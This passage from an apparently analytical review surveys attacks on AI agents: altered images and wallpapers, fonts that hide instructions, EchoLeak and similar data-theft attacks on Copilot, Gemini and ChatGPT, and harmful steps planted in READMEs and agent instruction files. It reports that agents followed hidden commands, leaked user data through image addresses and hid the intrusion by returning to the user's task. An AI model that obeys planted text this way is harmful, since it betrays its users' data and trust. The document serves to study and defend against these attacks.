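The test screens also all came from the same simulated computer and had the same resolution. A real wallpaper gets stretched or cropped to fit its owner's monitor, which could matter a great deal. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put an altered image on a web page and then moved it slightly. The attack worked in 11 of 12 trials with the image in its original place and in none of 96 with it elsewhere. But an attacker can prepare for movement. Han's team designed their pictures to work in several places on a page, and moving them lowered the success rate only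 from 97% to 86%.

A malicious reply from the model does not always lead to harm. Liu and colleagues measured how often it does in 600 trials on five open models, with a separate image for each model. The model produced the attacker's command in 84.5% of trials. The agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer, such as a copied file or a stopped service, happened in 20.3%. One agent produced the command every time but never did any damage, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. The most vulnerable model carried out the whole attack in 56% of its trials. Aichberger and colleagues counted replies that exactly matched the attacker's target, so their figures are best compared with the 84.5%. A larger share of those replies may lead to harm, because they were already in the format that the agent's software executes.

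In some of Liu's successful trials, the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to the user's task, so the user would have seen it finished.

### Whether a tiny success rate is enough

Aichberger and colleagues accept that these conditions may keep the overall success rate low. But they argue that if agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack with a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

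The arithmetic is correct, since one in a million of 300 million people is 300, but it is based on every user having the same small risk. In the team's own results, the attack's success rate was near 100% on the models they prepared for and 0% on the one they did not. The number of victims therefore depends mostly on how many people use an agent with a vulnerable model.

How many computers an altered wallpaper reaches depends on how many people use agents built on the targeted model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 million people use agents, 1% of them have an agent built on that model, and one in 5,000 of those has the altered wallpaper. That makes 600 people. If the agent sees an uncovered desktop in half of these cases, the attack reaches 300 computers, or one per million agent users. If the attacker cannot get hold of any widely used model, the attack reaches almost no computers,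 however many people use agents.

So the reply is sound only if popular agents use models that attackers can study. Seip and Hein argue that some will, because several companies build agents on freely available models. They altered one product picture in a mock web shop with five products, and agents chose that product in 83.7% of trials, compared with 20% with the original picture. The effect carried over to versions of the models that had received further training, so an attacker could prepare the picture on the public model without using the commercial product. But the picture, like Han's, was meant only to influence a choice, and Aichberger's failure on the fourth Llama model is a reason to doubt that long commands would carry over as well.

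An attack can reach more screens through social media than through wallpapers, because people have to download a wallpaper, whereas one popular post can appear in many feeds. Aichberger and colleagues add that a hijacked agent could itself share the post and spread the attack to other agents, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Pictures with readable text

An attacker who writes the instructions out in words does not need a copy of the model. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instructions, such as to upload or delete a private file, appeared in pop-ups, chat messages or emails. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the harmful task, and their verdict agreed with human judges 95% of the time.

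Some of the agents controlled a whole computer, and others controlled only a browser. The table shows how often a selection of them completed the harmful task.

| Model and type of agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
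| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates in agents that control a whole computer. The two Sonnet 3.7 rows give this some support, but the two types of agent faced different test cases. The browser agents could also read the page's code, so some may have found the instructions there rather than in the picture.

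A person looking at these pages would usually spot the attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that the user has handed over the task and is not watching. That assumption is fair for a pop-up that appears while the agent is working, but less convincing for a wallpaper, which the owner sees before choosing it and every day afterwards.

Readable instructions also work better when they fit what the user asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Someone who writes instructions on a wallpaper cannot know what the agent will be doing when it sees them. An altered image is less affected by this problem, since one patch worked with a dozen unrelated requests.

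An attacker might also hide the words, for example by making them too faint for a person to notice. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes this in "wallpaper forgery", a category that covers hidden or misleading text, images and instructions in a desktop background. The paper tests several kinds of attack in 332 scenarios, each with a picture of a screen and a request. Without added protection, ten models chose an unsafe action in 56% to 79% of the scenarios. But the paper gives no separate figure for wallpapers, and the scenarios also include fake adverts, forged prices and deceptive buttons, so the overall rate could be high even if the wallpapers rarely worked.

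### What is known about newer commercial models

All the models in VPI-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates may be too high for current agents. For altered images, the evidence on newer models comes from a much easier test. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success in 69.2% of trials on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7, without access to either model's internals.

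These tests measure how a model interprets a picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among other models, explains the usual procedure. The researchers ask the model to describe a picture in at most 25 words, and they count the attack as a success if the description is close enough to a subject they chose in advance. For example, the model might describe a photo of a dog as a photo of a boat.

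A mistake like that could matter to someone whose agent chooses products by their appearance, but it is far less serious than making an agent open a program and type a command. The model also sees only the altered picture, whereas a wallpaper shares the screenshot with icons, windows and text. None of these studies shows an altered image making a current commercial agent carry out a command of the attacker's choosing. They do show that keeping a model's internals secret does not fully protect it against altered images.

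### Defences and what they cost

Aichberger and colleagues suggest compressing, cropping or blurring screenshots, or adding random changes, to disrupt the attacker's careful adjustments. They warn that this could also make the agent worse at reading the screen, but did not measure by how much.

Han and colleagues measured how defences affected both the attack and ordinary tasks, using tasks that their agents always completed correctly when there was no attack or defence. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 91.9% of trials. JPEG compression reduced this to 75.2%, but the agents got about one ordinary task in ten wrong. A slight blur reduced it to 82.5% and did not harm ordinary tasks. Strong random noise reduced it to 45.7%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to 58.5%. Replacing the simple labels on page elements with random codes that changed at every step reduced the attack's success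 to 11.7%, but the agents completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the labels properly.

Telling the model to be careful is easy but does little good. When Cao and colleagues added a warning about attacks to the models' instructions, attacks succeeded less often for some combinations of model and website and more often for others.

Aichberger and colleagues also propose a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the screenshot, so an altered image cannot influence it directly. Some system designs go further and isolate the agent's planning component from the screen. The checker should easily detect that opening a pornographic website has nothing to do with setting a timer. A subtle change to a choice the user has left to the agent would be harder to detect. Han's team tested an existing tool that assesses the risk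 of each action before the agent performs it. Their attack, in which the agent only clicked on a product as the user had asked, succeeded just as often as before.

A wallpaper is easier to defend against than a product photo because an agent rarely needs to see it. Software could show a plain background whenever an agent is working, which would remove the altered image without blurring anything the agent has to read.

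## Fonts that make people and machines read different text

An AI agent that works from screenshots of a web page or document gets roughly what its user sees, but many assistants read the text stored in the file without rendering the page. A font controls how stored text looks on the screen, so someone who alters a font can make the visible text differ from the stored text.

### How a font turns codes into letters

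A computer stores each character as a number, called a code. A font file contains drawn shapes, called glyphs, and a table that links each code to a glyph. To display an "a", the computer looks up its code in the table and draws the linked glyph. In an ordinary font that glyph is shaped like an "a", but the computer doesn't check that it is. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a font malicious if it links one or more codes to the glyphs of other characters.

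Suppose a café's menu file stores the word "soup", but its font draws those four letters as "cake". Customers see "cake", but searching the file for "cake" finds nothing, and copying the word into a plain-text program gives "soup". An assistant that reads the stored text will say the café serves soup, while an agent that reads a screenshot will say it serves cake, and each will have read its input correctly.

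### Text that only the machine reads

An attacker can put instructions in the stored text and use a font that displays them as something harmless. Xiong's team hid passages this way in web pages and PDFs, then had language models read them. They counted an attack as successful when the hidden content appeared in the model's answer. Some passages promoted a company slogan and others a political view.

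In web pages, the slogan got through in 46.67% of trials and the political view in 20%. In PDFs, the rates were 70% and 63.33%. The researchers think the code surrounding the text of a web page interferes, but they did not test this. The rate for the political view in PDFs was 50% on the first attempt and rose to 63.33% with further attempts. Most of the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each is based on a few dozen trials.

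The altered font only keeps the person from noticing the hidden words. The model receives them as ordinary text, so the font doesn't make them more persuasive to it. White or tiny text also hides words from the person, but it can leave a suspicious gap on the page, whereas an altered font shows plausible words in their place.

The same team tested whether hidden text could make a model leak what its user had told it. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gmail through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools. Each simulated user mentioned personal data in the chat, then uploaded a file with hidden instructions to email that data to the attacker. The user had already authorised the email tool, so the model could send messages without further approval. The team ran 60 trials for each kind of data in each condition. The table shows how often the data reached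 the attacker, rounded to whole percentages.

| Data in the chat | Plain request | Plain request, after the user had asked for an ordinary email | Request disguised as something routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Ages | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Locations | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Social Security numbers | 0% | Generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card numbers | 0% | Generally refused | 30% |

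In some refusals, the model withheld the sensitive numbers but still wrote to the attacker to explain that it had left them out. It had not detected that the request came from a stranger.

The paper's statistical analysis found a clear effect only for the sensitivity of the data. Each step up in sensitivity, for example from a name to a phone number, cut the odds of a leak by about three-quarters. The effects of an earlier email and of the wording look large in the table, but according to the analysis they could be due to chance.

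These results are dated, because newer models have replaced all six used in the first experiment, which ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was the most easily influenced, and Xiong and colleagues suggested that greater language ability might make models more vulnerable.

A newer study gives little support to that idea. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The models then reviewed the same papers with one hidden instruction added that asked for a favourable review. A human reader saw something like a copyright notice in its place. The table shows how many of the papers that first scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or more after the researchers added the instruction.

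| Model and release date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

The newest model in the test was among the easiest to sway, so a recent release date does not protect a model. How a company trains its models probably matters more. GPT-5.4 is also a stricter reviewer, which makes a score of 8 harder to reach. But even when any increase is counted, it raised its score for only 9.5% of these papers, compared with about three-quarters for the Gemini models. Some of the small increases may be ordinary variation between two readings of nearly the same paper.

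The hidden instruction was blunt and of a well-known type. If models mostly learn to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues argue, GPT-5.4 might do worse against a subtler request. In Li and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3 Flash, wording changed the result more than anything else they varied.

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers, though the reported cases used simpler methods than fonts. ICLR's 2026 rules treat hiding such instructions as research misconduct.

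### Text that only the person reads

A font can also show people words that a machine cannot recognize in the stored text. The browser-security company LayerX built a web page that did this and tested it in December 2025. Visitors saw steps to follow on their own computer to find a hidden surprise related to the video game BioShock. The steps would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The stored text was mostly harmless fan fiction, plus a stretch of characters that looked like noise.

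LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All of them said it posed no security concern, and in many cases they encouraged the user to go ahead. Questions designed to help them find the threat did not change their answers.

The assistants gave a wrong answer about a page they could only partly read. This was not prompt injection, because they followed no planted instructions. Users would have run the commands themselves, as in a ClickFix attack, and Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) also makes this connection. The font adds false reassurance from an assistant, which affects people who were careful enough to ask for a second opinion.

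In LayerX's test, all eleven assistants read a page's code without rendering the page. LayerX, which sells protection against browser attacks, concludes that every AI system is vulnerable to this one, but its test supports that claim only for assistants that read pages this way. An agent working from a screenshot would have seen the visible message, though it might still have misjudged the danger.

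### Whether the vendors should have acted

LayerX reported the problem to the companies in mid-December 2025. Microsoft accepted the report within a day and, according to LayerX, is the only vendor to have fully addressed the problem. Google first gave the report high priority but closed it in late January because it could not identify a scenario with significant harm to users and considered the attack too reliant on social engineering (manipulating people). Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and the maker of Dia all rejected the report within three days, and most called it out of scope for their bug-reporting programmes.

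They have a reasonable case, because these programmes mainly cover flaws that let an attacker break into a system or an account, and LayerX's page didn't use the assistant to do either. Perplexity pointed out that no code ran on its servers and nobody got past its access controls. It compared the victim to someone who follows bad advice from any website. The maker of Dia accepts reports of prompt injection, but only when an attack automatically steals data or acts without the user's authority. Without a limit like this, every wrong answer from a chatbot could count as a security flaw.

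However, the user in LayerX's test had asked specifically about safety, and the assistants answered with unfounded confidence. A company can correct this even if it doesn't consider it a vulnerability. As one fix that requires no new detection technology, LayerX recommends that assistants avoid calling a page safe when they cannot render it and compare the result with the stored text.

### Fonts in a file and fonts on the computer

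All these experiments used fonts that came with the page or document. The browser or PDF reader loads such a font automatically, so a person uses it just by opening the page or giving the file to an assistant. People also download and install fonts to use in any program.

No published study appears to show an installed font harming an AI agent. Such a font would be awkward for an attacker to use, because the attacker could not know which words it would display. If it drew the wrong letters, it would garble the user's own documents, and the user would soon remove it. It would also leave the stored text unchanged, so an agent that reads files directly would be unaffected.

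Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, a free font released in July 2026, shows that an installable font can make letters ambiguous. It draws each letter as a thin outline over a blurred shape of a different letter. According to the company, an AI model given an image of the text reads the outlines, while a person a little further away reads the blurred letters. The font's stated purpose is to hide writing from AI, but *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI* (Dugnutt, 2026) reports that casual tests suggest it doesn't work very well.

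### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Some writers publish text that machines will misread, because they don't want AI companies to collect their work. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* describes ShieldFont, a web font from a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry. About a quarter of the stored words differ from the visible ones. Each replacement is the same grammatical type as the visible word, so the stored text still reads fluently. In the studio's tests, 55.8% of the passages no longer made their original factual claim. An agent reading such a page could give its user false information even though nobody had attacked the agent.

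Sans AI, from RMIT University in Melbourne, replaces the stored characters with arbitrary codes that only the accompanying font can display. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, examined its output for web pages and also found a notice that sighted visitors don't see. It is a request for AI systems not to read or reproduce the text, and to tell the user that the author has withheld consent. Technically, this is an attempt to steer an agent with text its user cannot see, although many people would think the purpose fair.

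These fonts cause trouble for blind readers, whose screen-reading software relies on stored text. In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a screen-reader user describes opening a one-page Sans AI document and hearing that its content was empty. Claude got nothing from the stored text either, but then read all nine paragraphs by looking at the page as an image.

### Comparing the two versions

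Software can check for a mismatch by extracting a page's stored text, then drawing the page with its fonts and using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text. If the two versions differ a lot, something may be wrong. LayerX recommends this comparison and suggests a higher risk score when the stored text looks harmless but the visible text contains instructions to run commands.

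*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that applies the comparison more selectively. It first looks for stored passages that resemble instructions to a language model. It then draws the smallest part of the page that contains the passage, reads that part with OCR, and raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are missing from the visible text. The OCR check matters because a research paper about AI may quote such instructions openly.

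This method suits hidden instructions like those in the reviewing experiment. It would probably miss LayerX's page, where the stored text contained nothing like an instruction and the visible words were the dangerous ones. It also depends on recognising a suspicious passage, so it could miss false information phrased as an ordinary fact.

A full comparison covers both directions but produces more false alarms. ShieldFont pages would fail it, as would some legitimate pages with invisible descriptions for screen readers, and OCR errors can also cause mismatches. A mismatch is a good reason for an agent to ask its user which version to trust, but it does not prove that anyone meant harm. Comparison also assumes that people and OCR software read the same drawn letter alike, and Decoy Font tries to make them read it differently.

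LayerX also suggests inspecting the font file for unusual links between character codes and glyphs. This could catch an altered font before anyone reads the page, but it could also flag legitimate fonts such as ShieldFont and Sans AI, which need such links to work. Xiong and colleagues tested their fonts on 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them.

An agent could avoid the comparison by reading only the page as displayed, so that it sees the same words as its user. But it would lose useful information in the page's code, such as where a link leads, and would be more exposed to altered images.

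## Shared documents, emails and calendar invitations

Workplace assistants search their user's mail, files and calendar to answer questions. Anyone who knows an employee's address can usually add something to all three by emailing the employee, sharing a document or sending a calendar invitation. The assistant may then read the outsider's text even if the employee never opens it.

### How an assistant puts an answer together

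Suppose an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot how much is left in the travel budget. The model behind Copilot did not learn the answer in training, so Copilot searches for it. According to Aim Labs, the research team that discovered EchoLeak, the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot puts the question and what it finds into the model's input, and the model writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

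Many of these systems search by meaning. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. The comparison doesn't take into account who wrote a passage, so a stranger's email about travel budgets can end up in the model's input beside the finance department's spreadsheet. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works. Aim Labs reports that Copilot retrieved its test email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

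Other assistants gather their material differently. Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, searches sources that the organisation has connected in advance. The Gemini app for individuals has a central model that plans the work and calls separate agents for the calendar, mail and household devices. ChatGPT uses connectors to link services such as Google Drive to the user's account. In all of them, outside text can reach the model that writes the answer.

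### EchoLeak and the safeguards it passed

In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider's email caused Copilot to leak internal data when an employee later asked it a work question. Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for prompt injection, but the researchers' email read like an ordinary request to its recipient, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, and its web page loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found a gap in each defence. Copilot's answer then included an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

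Anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation and the files Copilot had retrieved. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Copilot did not list the email among its sources.

### Other ways in

Noma Security found a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise and published it in December 2025. The attacker hid instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives the example of a document about budgets, which the attacker could share without the employee receiving a notification. When any employee later searched for budgets, Gemini retrieved the document and followed its instructions. The employee got a normal answer while emails, calendar entries or company documents went to the attacker, again through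 an image. Noma reported the flaw to Google in May or June 2025 (accounts differ), and Google fixed it before Noma published.

Michael Bargury's attack on ChatGPT, from August 2025, also used a document, which looked like a company policy on meetings but contained instructions in tiny white text, a cruder way of hiding words than an altered font. When the user asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the connected Google Drive for API keys, which work like passwords for software, and sent them out in the address of an image. The keys and the victim were invented for the demonstration. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the account by Bargury's team, says any other connected service could leak data the same way. OpenAI already checked whether image addresses were safe, but the team found a trusted service that would record the data for them. Their account doesn't describe a fix.

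*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports the widest range of consequences. The researchers put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation's title along with the rest of the calendar. The attacks made Gemini delete appointments, reveal the titles of meetings and emails, start a Zoom call that showed the user on video, switch on a boiler and open a window. In several cases, Gemini acted only after the user had replied to its answer, for example by saying thank you.

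The researchers describe fourteen scenarios, but they did not carry out three of them (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading worm) and argue for those from other results. They rate 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, but only ten of the fourteen on their list, or 71%, have that rating. The ratings are judgements, and the researchers attacked only their own accounts, so the study is good evidence that these attacks were possible but not of how reliably they worked. Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and introduced defences for all users before the paper came out.

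*SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack that used a link rather than a document. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address and had a request for Copilot written into it. When an employee clicked on it, Copilot carried out the request as if the employee had typed it. This could leak email subjects, security codes, meeting details and company files. The usual advice to check where a link leads would not have helped, because this one did lead to Microsoft. Copilot had a safeguard that made images in its answers harmless, but it took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already loaded the image. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, fixed it in June 2026.

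Nobody has reported criminals using any of these five attacks. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. The only evidence that criminals haven't used the other four is the lack of reports, which is weaker because victims would have had little to notice. A GeminiJack victim, for example, received the answer they had asked for.

### Whether "zero-click" is the right label

Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. In phone hacking, the term usually describes spyware that takes over a phone when a message arrives, without the owner doing anything. None of the five attacks worked that way. The table lists them from least to most human involvement.

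| Attack | What the attacker supplied | What the person did | Earlier choices that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a work question | Using Copilot |
| GeminiJack | Document, email or invitation | Ran a routine search | The organisation had connected its mail, files and calendar |
| Calendar study | Invitation or email | Asked about events or emails, and sometimes replied to the answer | Calendar settings, connected devices and apps |
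| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked on it | Using Copilot's company search |
| Bargury's document | Document | Uploaded it, or had it in Google Drive, and asked for a summary | Connecting Google Drive to ChatGPT |

Researchers use the label "zero-click" loosely. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma considers its attack zero-click because it starts automatically when the target completes a search. Zenity Labs calls its attack "0-click" even when the user uploads the harmful file, because the attack needs no further clicks after that. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a version in which the attacker shares the document to the victim's Drive, which fits the label better. Nassi and colleagues use "1/2-click" because their victim has to ask about meetings or emails, but most people check these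 several times a day.

The label is fair if it means that the victim never has to interact with the harmful item, which rules out phishing training as a defence. Most staff in Ho and colleagues' hospital trial ignored the email about a shared medical document, but an assistant could still retrieve such an email for them.

In the calendar study, the user's settings made a difference, although "zero-click" suggests that nothing the user did earlier mattered. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The strictest setting stops a stranger from placing text in the calendar unnoticed. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They also point out that Google gives users a reason to avoid the middle option by warning that it may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts. That option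 also doesn't block invitations from a spouse, boss or former friend who is already a contact. For EchoLeak, by contrast, Aim Labs knew of no setting, even an administrator's, that would have prevented the attack.

### Why access permissions did not help

Companies already control who can read which files, and these controls worked in every case. When Copilot opens a salary spreadsheet for a manager, the software confirms that the manager may see it. Anyone may email the manager, and the answer appears on the manager's own screen. Each of these steps is allowed, but the controls do not check whose words led Copilot to pick out the salaries and put them in the address of an image.

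Aim Labs uses the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. In such an attack, Copilot acts as what David C calls a "confusable deputy". The attacker doesn't need a password because, according to Varonis, they effectively inherit the victim's access.

Stricter permissions would still reduce the damage, since an employee who can read only one team's files cannot leak another's. But they would not stop the attack, because the assistant needs access to some private data to be useful.

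Google had also tried to separate the Gemini app's agents by letting only the central model call on them. But the calendar agent passed event titles to the central model, so text in a stranger's invitation reached the one component that could operate the boiler. The researchers used this route to get from the calendar to the rest of the house.

Under the rule that David C relays, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from comparing a client's email with an internal price list, which is the kind of work people buy it for. Reddy and Gujral suggest a milder approach, in which Copilot keeps outside emails separate from internal documents and marks the emails as text whose instructions it must not follow. They accept that Copilot might then overlook relevant information. Experiments by Ye and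 colleagues suggest that the model might also ignore the marking.

### What the vendors changed

The vendors concentrated on blocking the ways data could get out. This was an obvious place to start because EchoLeak, GeminiJack, SearchLeak and Bargury's attack all sent data through an image that the user's browser loaded automatically. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it, and reportedly gave customers a way to keep external messages out of some answers. The security company Tenable noticed that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and links as it once had, but then found another way to get data out.

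Google also made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, tightened its handling of web addresses and added classifiers to detect planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues propose their own set of defences, which they did not test. They estimate that it would reduce all fourteen of their risks to medium or lower, with six, including opened windows and stolen emails, remaining at medium.

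After GeminiJack, Google changed how the affected products work with their search systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google also fully separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness.

Researchers kept finding new flaws in the same products. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack through calendar invitations, this time with the instructions in the event's description. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the attack could get around the calendar's privacy controls but no longer works. The same month, Radware published an attack on ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in mid-December, about three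 months after Radware reported it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

### Disclosures since July 2026

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs, the new name of the team that had found EchoLeak, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each started with an email that the victim did not have to open, and took effect when the victim later asked Copilot for something. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three routes for sending data out: an image address, a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran. The last is the most worrying, because Microsoft's documentation said that the isolated environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic.

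Microsoft fixed the three between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no attack on a customer. ReLeak was the work of researchers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a "campaign". The researchers found three new ways to get data out of a product that Microsoft had already repaired, which supports their conclusion, reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

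Other attacks from 2026 gave the attacker more lasting control. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a user's question about a malicious document could open a live channel into the Copilot session. The attacker could then send requests, read the replies and decide what to ask next, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to decide every step in advance. The same month, Varonis published CoSnitch, which combined harmful links with changes to Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft has fixed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

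An employee who clicked a single link in ChatGPT could create a new agent with access to the mail, calendar and storage they had already connected. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* warns that this agent could have kept working long after the click. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Schneier, a security expert, wrote in August 2025 that no AI agent was secure against attacks of this kind. A reader commented that data theft is fairly easy to block, but that it is harder to stop instructions telling an agent to leave something out, such as the inconsistencies in a proposal. ReLeak suggests that the reader was too optimistic about data theft, but the point about omissions still seems right.

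*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, July 2026) described instructions that spread between Word files through Copilot. A hidden line in one document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same line into the finished file (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*). Blocking outgoing data does not stop this attack, because no data leaves the company. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing, and two fixes in that time did not remove the underlying flaw.

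The employee who used Copilot to write the report then becomes a carrier. McCann (2026) notes in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* that people routinely share such files by email, SharePoint and Teams. A colleague who receives one gets a report from someone they know, and a rule that treats only documents from outside the company as untrusted would let it through.

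## Templates, copied projects and instruction files

People usually start a software project by copying a template, a company's demonstration or someone else's finished program, most often from the code-sharing site GitHub, and changing what they need. This saves days of routine setup, and a project with thousands of users looks like a safe choice. The copy includes every file in the project, including many that the person never opens. A coding agent, which writes and runs code for its user, may read or trigger some of these files as soon as it starts work.

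### Files an agent reads and settings that run

A README explains what a project does and how to install it. Developers usually write it for people, but an agent installing the project also reads it and follows the steps.

An instruction file is a text file that coding agents read automatically for guidance on a project, such as which commands to use and which folders to leave alone. OpenAI's Codex and several other agents look for one called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

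Settings files can make software run commands without the language model deciding whether the commands make sense. Many editors can run a command when someone opens a folder, for example to start a test server. Some coding agents have similar features, as do package managers, the programs that download the components a project needs.

A model may ignore a suspicious instruction in a README, and better models may do so more often. A better model gives no added protection against commands in a settings file, but the software's maker can block them with a fixed rule, as Microsoft did with macros, or have the software prompt users to confirm that they trust the folder.

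Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, also distinguish files that execute from files that instruct. They describe a malicious editor settings file in a fake coding challenge, the kind of exercise an employer might set for a job applicant. The file would fetch and run outside code once someone opened the project, which an applicant who wants the job has a strong reason to do. Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, in March 2026, and no antivirus engine on the service flagged it for several days. The outside code resembled campaigns against IT workers that researchers often attribute to North Korea.

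Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also found two settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to other companies' servers instead of Anthropic's. Such a server could read the user's prompts, source code and passwords, or send harmful replies to the agent. Google does not report that either server did so.

### Instructions planted in a README

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested whether an agent would follow a harmful step in a README. They collected 500 READMEs from real GitHub projects in five programming languages and added to each one an instruction to send a private file from the user's computer to an outside server. A computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 then tried to set up the projects. The team counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the computer, and the success rate reached 85%.

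The planted text was in plain sight and read like part of the setup. The programming language and the text's position in the README made little difference. The method of sending the file mattered more. The agent sent the file in six of seven trials when the instruction was to upload it to a file-sharing service, but in only one of seven when the instruction was to email it. Kao and colleagues think the model had learned to be cautious about email but not about other ways of sharing files. With seven trials per condition, these rates are rough.

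The agent also followed links from the README to other files and obeyed instructions in them. Kao and colleagues suggest limiting agents to one level of links. Their figures give little support to this limit, because the attack worked at least as well when the instructions were one link away as when they were in the README.

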